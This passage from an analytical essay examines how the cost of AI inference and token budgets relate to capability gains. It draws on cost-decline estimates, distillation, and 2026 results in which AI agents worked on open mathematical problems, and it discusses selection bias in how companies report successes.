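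The reanalysis has the opposite weakness. Looking only at successes makes agents seem cheaper than they are, because models tend to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. Counting the failures raised the costs of several reasoning models, but there was still no upward trend. Failures also add the cost of redoing the work. If an agent costs 3% as much as an engineer and the engineer has to redo half the tasks, the total is 53% of what the engineer alone would have cost, plus the time spent finding out which half failed.

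With no limit on cost, horizons doubled about every three months. They still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human's pay. Even if the last part of each model's curve is as expensive as Ord calculated, customers could refuse to pay for it and still see nearly the same rate of improvement.

### A cost that falls every year

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning often improves results through longer outputs, that harder tasks tend to need more steps, and that users pay for those steps each time. Its main reply is that the price of any given result falls quickly.

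On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold per year. Epoch AI attributes such savings to smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper hardware.

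The decline may slow. Models below some minimum size may be unable to do general work as agents, and small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to be brittle. These small models also do particularly well on benchmarks, so a benchmark may overstate the pace of the decline for ordinary work.

This reply contradicts Ord less than it seems to. Ord asked what a new ability costs when the best available model first gains it, while Epoch AI asked what the same ability costs later. The cost of new abilities can rise every year while the cost of existing ones falls. Ord expected prices to fall after each advance, so the remaining dispute is over how long users have to wait for that.

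Epoch AI questions Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning because he read the slope from a few dots on a chart without absolute numbers, and because better training methods can change it. In one study at much smaller scale, one method's slope was more than twice that of another on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, making reinforcement learning as effective as inference for each tenfold increase. Only developers have the training curves that could show which figure is right for current models.

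### Trading training for inference

If training becomes too expensive, a developer can partly replace it with inference. Ord cites Andy Jones's 2021 work on the board game Hex, where the programs combine a neural network that judges positions with a search that looks ahead. More training improves the network's judgments, and more inference lets the search examine more moves. A weaker network with more search can therefore play as well as a stronger one with less.

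According to Ord, both Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson found that matching 100 times as much training takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference, or 1.5 tenfold increases in inference for each tenfold increase in training. Combined with Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, this ratio implies that matching a hundredfold increase in initial training, about one generation of GPT models, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

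Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off among recent language models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He reports this as 1.4 tenfold steps, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 steps. If the model with less training was also smaller, each token would take less computation, so the increase in compute would be smaller still. These figures are imprecise because the comparison averages over different models.

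Spending less on training and more on inference saves money only for models that people use sparingly. Suppose a developer could cut training costs from $1 billion to $100 million by accepting 14 times as much inference. If inference would have cost $10 million over the model's lifetime, it rises to $140 million, and the developer saves $770 million overall. If it would have cost $1 billion, it rises to $14 billion, and the developer loses $12.1 billion. The developer breaks even if lifetime inference would originally have cost about $69 million.

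According to Ord, major AI companies already spend more on running their models than on training them. They therefore have good reason to trade in the other direction, training more to save on inference. Ruiloba Portilla found signs of this in model sizes, which have shrunk by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make best use of a fixed training budget. Developers also train these models on more text than that budget alone would justify. Very large inference budgets make more sense for a hard problem that needs solving only once.

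### Making a long answer cheap next time

A long output can also become training data. A developer has a model work on many problems with a large token budget, keeps the good solutions, and trains a new model to produce similar solutions with fewer tokens. The new model can then use a large budget to solve harder problems, and the developer can repeat the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

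AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, improved in a similar way. Its search found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and training taught the network to choose those moves directly, so the next search started from a better network.

Suppose a developer spends $4 million generating ten million tokens on each of 10,000 problems, or $400 per problem. If training on the results lets the next model do similar work with a tenth of the tokens, each later use costs $360 less. Leaving out the cost of training, the savings cover the $4 million after about 11,000 uses.

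This requires a reliable way to check solutions, because the new model will also learn from any wrong answers that pass the check. If a task needs some minimum number of written steps, training can eliminate unnecessary steps but can't go below that minimum. The model may also learn to solve problems like those in the data without getting better at unfamiliar ones.

Ruiloba Portilla points out that it is not publicly known whether developers run the full cycle. Falling inference costs do make it easier to afford, and some of the effect is already visible in shorter outputs. For instance, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

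### How many years of falling prices pay for one step

If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of r each year, the time needed to pay for one tenfold increase in spending is

years = 1 / log₁₀(r)

The table applies this to several published estimates. The last column covers all five steps from 100 tokens to ten million.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the estimate comes from | One step | Five steps |
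|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Epoch AI, lower figure | 17 months | 7.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, upper figure | 12 months | 5 years |
| 27 times | Ruiloba Portilla, weighted average without an outlier | 8 months | 3.5 years |
| 50 times | Epoch AI's earlier median | 7 months | 2.9 years |
| 73 times | Ruiloba Portilla, median | 6 months | 2.7 years |
| 82 times | An estimate for the price per token, cited by Ruiloba Portilla | 6 months | 2.6 years |

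Ruiloba Portilla's own estimates, which track the cost of running a collection of tests called the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, are very sensitive to the method. Including the outlier, which reflects how expensive o1 was, raises the weighted average from a factor of 27 a year to about 32,000. Epoch AI's earlier figure was the median of estimates ranging from 9 to 900, and Epoch AI has since said that this work ignored reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to contaminated benchmarks. The slower rates at the top of the table are safer for planning.

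Competition can also lower the price suddenly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on that index at about a third of the cost. A user who switched could run about three times as much inference for the same money, which is nearly half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale.

These declines are for a fixed level of capability, and someone who always buys the best model sees much smaller declines. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the output price fell by 20%, from $50 to $40 per million tokens. The price of rereading cached text fell by 60%, so the cost of the ten-million-token agent run priced above fell by about 42%, from $17 to $10. The cost of running agents has therefore fallen faster than the cost of long chains of thought, at least at OpenAI.

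Ord estimates that the number of tokens models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold in the seven years after GPT-2. That is five tenfold steps, or a factor of 5.2 per year, which is close to the lower of Epoch AI's two figures for the yearly decline in price. If prices fall at that rate, users could keep adding tokens at the historical pace without spending much more per task, as long as the savings come from cheaper computation or better models and not just from easier benchmarks.

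## What large token budgets have done on unsolved research problems

Cheaper tokens matter most to people whose problem is worth solving at almost any price, most clearly those working on famous unsolved research problems. In RE-Bench, METR's 2024 comparison of AI models and people on machine-learning research tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview and several Claude models still gained less from extra time than people did (see the chart in the Forethought essay).

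Two years later, AI systems have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. One solution came after a system generated 130 billion tokens, about four tenfold increases over ten million. These successes show that very large budgets can lead to solutions, but they are much weaker evidence of how much each tenfold increase contributed.

### One problem gives a jump

Results on a single open problem can't show a steady gain, because there are no easier and harder problems to average over. They stay flat as the token budget grows, then may jump if the model solves the problem. The model has no answer key to check whether it is close, and nobody knows how hard the problem is, so nobody can predict how many more tokens a solution would take.

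Suppose a model makes separate attempts of a million generated tokens each, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. An even chance of solving the problem would take about 693,000 attempts, or roughly 700 billion tokens. If the chance per attempt were one in a billion, an even chance would take roughly 700 trillion tokens. A thousand failed attempts would not be enough to tell which of the two cases was true.

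Far fewer tokens may be enough if the attempts build on one another. Suppose the solution depends on six ideas, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next one. The chance of finding all six in one attempt is still one in a million. But if the agents can recognize each idea and save it for later attempts, they need only 57 attempts, or 57 million tokens, for an even chance of finding all six. That is about a twelve-thousandth of the earlier figure.

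The saving depends on recognizing a good idea before the solution is complete. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will help solve the problem.

### From millions of tokens to 130 billion

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the function's zeros that determine the primes all lie on one line. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at proving it. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

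The result took 31 million generated tokens over two sessions. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the task. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The person prompting Claude was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. The result combines earlier work by several mathematicians in a new way.

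This result doesn't show that deeper work beats many quick tries. Anthropic gives only the total number of tokens, not the split between the two efforts, and a single success could be due to luck rather than longer work.

The largest published count comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether the speeds in a flow that starts out smooth can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

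OpenAI counted 130 billion tokens over the 88-hour run. For 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens each, or 41 a second. At 50 tokens a second, they would have produced about 158 billion. The agents also sent each other 2.7 million messages, an average of one per agent about every 20 minutes, or one for roughly every 48,000 tokens generated. The per-agent averages are rough because the number of agents changed during the run.

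OpenAI had started with all the open Millennium Prize problems, a few other important ones and some easier ones. The agents generated about 300 billion tokens across all of them. The only other problem OpenAI reported solving in this effort was a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours. At the same average speed, they would have generated about 740 million tokens. Most of the remaining 170 billion tokens therefore went to problems that the agents did not solve.

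Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, excluding the text the agents read. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI released hundreds more results from its internal model, and these needed far fewer tokens. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each took 1 to 20 million tokens. Three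 hours at 100 tokens a second comes to 1.1 million, the low end of that range.

All four costs in the table use GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million generated tokens, to make them easier to compare. The Euler row is an estimate based on the number of agents and hours.

| Result | Generated tokens | Agents | Tokens per agent | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average October result | 1 to 20 million | Usually 1 | 1 to 20 million | $50 to $1,000 |
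| Zeros on the line | 31 million | About 60 | About 0.5 million | $1,550 |
| Euler equations | About 740 million | Nearly 100 | About 7 million | $37,000 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | 130 billion | About 10,000 | About 13 million | $6.5 million |

The totals differ by a factor of thousands, but agents averaged no more than about 20 million tokens each in any row. Nearly all of the extra tokens on Navier–Stokes came from running more agents rather than running each one longer. The rows don't form a scaling curve, because they cover different problems and models from two companies. Still, they suggest that ten million tokens is enough for some open problems, and that developers who want to use far more do so mainly by adding agents that can share their findings.

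### What the agents started with

OpenAI's researchers shaped the search by giving different groups of agents different versions of the problem. In two versions the goal was to prove that flows always stay smooth, and in the other two to prove that they can break down. When the agents solved the Euler problem, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.

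Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such insights. Partway through, the researchers also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. So the number of tokens was not the only thing that changed, even within this one run.

The agents also benefited from human work that began years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The Millennium Prize problem requires a smooth force, and AI systems appear to have added that step.

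A head start like this can save many tokens. If a published method supplies two of the ideas in the six-idea example, the chance that a single attempt succeeds rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. An even chance of success then takes 7 billion tokens instead of 700 billion, a saving of two tenfold steps. Estimating what the Navier–Stokes tokens achieved would require knowing how many ideas the agents already had, which is partly what the dispute over credit is about.

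The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working from the same method with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. They announced a solution for the Euler equations with a smooth force 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had begun work on 1 September after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realized that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

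According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest, without directly accusing anyone, that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In November the pair announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

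The rumor may have mattered even if it contained no mathematics, because someone deciding where to spend millions of dollars will be more willing to try a problem that others have reportedly solved. The token count doesn't include the value of that information.

### Progress that accumulates

The clearest example of agents building on one another's work comes from a problem that mathematicians had already solved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a complete, machine-checkable version of the proof that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor found in the 1990s. The agents posted statements on a shared platform, checked one another's statements and proved them. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

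The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth, and about 29,500 by the eleventh, when they finished. Between the second day and the eleventh, working time grew 5.5-fold and the number of theorems grew 14-fold. If the agents used tokens at a steady rate, their output grew faster than their token use. With a constant gain per tenfold increase in tokens, progress would have slowed sharply. The number of theorems is a crude measure because a few are far deeper than the rest, but it illustrates why attempts that share results can follow a very different curve from independent ones.

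The agents sometimes badly misjudged how much work remained. On the morning of the fifth day, they still allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur. They proved the last part at about 9:40 that evening.

The agents knew in advance which major theorems the proof needed and could divide them into smaller statements. Another agent usually checked that a statement was true before an agent tried to prove it. Nobody has such a plan for an open problem, so agents may prove thousands of correct statements without getting closer to the goal.

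Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November 2026, required both finding an approach and carrying it out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's letter about the proof. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead and, Alpöge writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions, on 16 November.

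Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several Lean checkers the day after the announcement. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

Alpöge did not disclose how much computation the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and an unpublished AI-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. At a guess of ten tokens per line and 500 per page, writing both out once would take about 300 million tokens. Some of the lines may be automatic boilerplate, as about a fifth of the Fermat code was, but the estimate leaves out all the reasoning, failed attempts and rewriting, so the true total is probably much higher.

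Claude failed to prove the hypothesis with 31 million tokens in the summer, then proved it with Alpöge in the autumn. This doesn't show how much a larger budget helps, because the second effort also started from an expert's plan and a new result from OpenAI, and probably used a better model. After the first attempt, Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, so spending more tokens on the same approach might have achieved nothing.

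### Two sets of research problems

To see what extra spending adds, evaluators need a fixed list of problems and a record of every attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of this kind, with 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty from the 652 still open on his website. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean without human help, and it gets $300 and up to 72 hours of working time per problem.

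GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and variations in the agent program, which raised the total to five. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Eleven times the spending therefore raised the share of solved problems from 3% to 7%, or by about four points per tenfold increase in spending.

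Epoch AI warns that the extra attempts did not follow a fixed procedure, and three additional solutions are too few to establish a slope. The results for individual problems are more informative. Astra solved the first two problems in all ten attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt. Its ten attempts at the other three problems produced four solutions, each costing more than $300. The benchmark's budget was therefore too low to show that the model could sometimes solve those three problems.

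On the remaining 63 problems, all 172 attempts failed. Most of these problems had between two and five attempts, too few to tell us much about any one of them. A model that solves a problem 63% of the time will still fail three times in a row about once in 20. But taken together, the failures show that few of these problems can have been close to solvable for the model. If every attempt had had a 2% chance of success, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only 3%.

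Some of the budget goes to writing proofs in Lean rather than finding them. A Lean proof can't cite a known theorem until someone has written that theorem in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long. Writing it in Lean later took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result. A model could therefore find the right argument for $100 and still fail the benchmark because it ran out of money while formalizing it.

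First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, avoids this by having experts grade ordinary written proofs. In October, it gave five systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved with proofs of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate agent program running on the same model, solved nine for $1,888.

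That is two more problems for 52 times the money, or about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending. The first seven solutions cost about $5 each, and the other two cost an extra $926 each. The gap was also two problems in the previous round, at costs of $117 and $3,200. With only ten problems, one lucky solution would change the gain per tenfold increase by six points. ProofCouncil also organizes the work differently, so its advantage may not come from spending alone.

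The slope is about three times as steep as on the Erdős problems. One likely reason is that First Proof chose problems with short solutions, so none could be completely out of reach. Unsolved problems can't be chosen this way because nobody knows how long their solutions are.

A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cost about as much as ProofCouncil, but all its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. With $2,000, a model at that level could not solve a single problem that the better model could solve for a few dollars.

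### The runs that nobody announces

Companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody can calculate the success rate behind most of the famous results. The benchmark paper *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, repeats this criticism and others that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture. Companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost. It's also unclear how much human experts guided the work, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies don't run different models on the same problems, which makes it hard to see when models first became able to solve them.

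When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that it had tried other major problems without success (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The quoted statement doesn't include the number of problems tried or tokens used. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI solved ten problems out of 12 attempted or ten out of 10,000, which would be very different achievements.

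The October release was better in this respect. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried.

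OpenAI tried about 17 problems for each one that the model fully solved. If the failed attempts used as many tokens as the successful ones, each full solution took 17 million to 340 million tokens, rather than the 1 to 20 million used by the successful attempt alone. The number of solutions may still change. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and 42% of the proofs had a complete Lean certificate.

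The Erdős results allow the same comparison without guessing. The most expensive successful attempt cost $1,384. Total spending, including failed attempts, was about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, more than 30 times as much. Counting only the successful runs would make it seem that solving an important open problem costs a few hundred dollars.

Selection also affects estimates of how much a larger budget helps. A developer stops a run when it succeeds, and moves agents off problems where they make no progress, as OpenAI did. The longest published runs are therefore mostly ones that people had reason to continue. A user who spends 130 billion tokens on a randomly chosen open problem should not expect the same result.

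The selection matters for prediction, because a user with one particular problem needs to know the chance of solving that one. It doesn't make the proofs less impressive or useful. If a company solves 6% of a long list of open problems, mathematicians still gain hundreds of results.

### When tokens are not what runs short

Proofs are unusually well suited to large token budgets because Lean can identify one correct argument among thousands of wrong ones. But a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. No one had yet done this for the formalized results when Leech and colleagues wrote about the October release four days after it appeared.

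Lean also can't check whether a proof is readable or gives proper credit to earlier work. In First Proof, 30 expert reviewers also graded these qualities. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven with ProofCouncil. But the writing stayed weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores. These results are some evidence that larger budgets can improve work that no program can grade, at least where the model can look up what it needs.

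Someone also has to decide which questions are worth answering. Bloom chose the Erdős problems, and OpenAI's researchers chose to focus on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. Claude's result on the zeros was a by-product of a different task, and Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate it. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. If people value a proof mainly for what they learn from it, progress is limited by the time they need to understand it, and generating another 170 million lines of Lean would not help when no one can read the 17 million already generated.

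Williams says the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The evidence from mathematics can't settle that question, and METR's longest time horizons also come from tasks with checkable answers. The improvement in citations is some evidence that the ability extends further, but citing sources for mathematics is only slightly different from doing mathematics, and the improvement was measured on just ten problems.

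Slow feedback can limit progress even when the final answer is easy to check. Grey Enlightenment, describing the formalization of a smaller result at home, reports that each round of rewriting and compiling a proof took 10 to 30 minutes. At 100 tokens a second, a model could generate 120,000 tokens during a 20-minute wait, but only the compiler's output would show which of them were useful. The model can work on other parts of the proof in the meantime, as the Fermat agents did, but only while there are parts that don't depend on the missing answer.

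Laboratory experiments can take far longer. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in sequence, each lasting a week, and a model generates a million tokens to plan each one. At 100 tokens a second, planning adds less than three hours to each week. Ten times as many tokens would add about 28 hours, so the project would finish sooner only if better planning eliminated at least three of the 20 experiments. Dividing the planning among several agents would shorten the wait before each experiment, but not the experiment. If five of the experiments are unavoidable, the project will take at least five weeks with any token budget.
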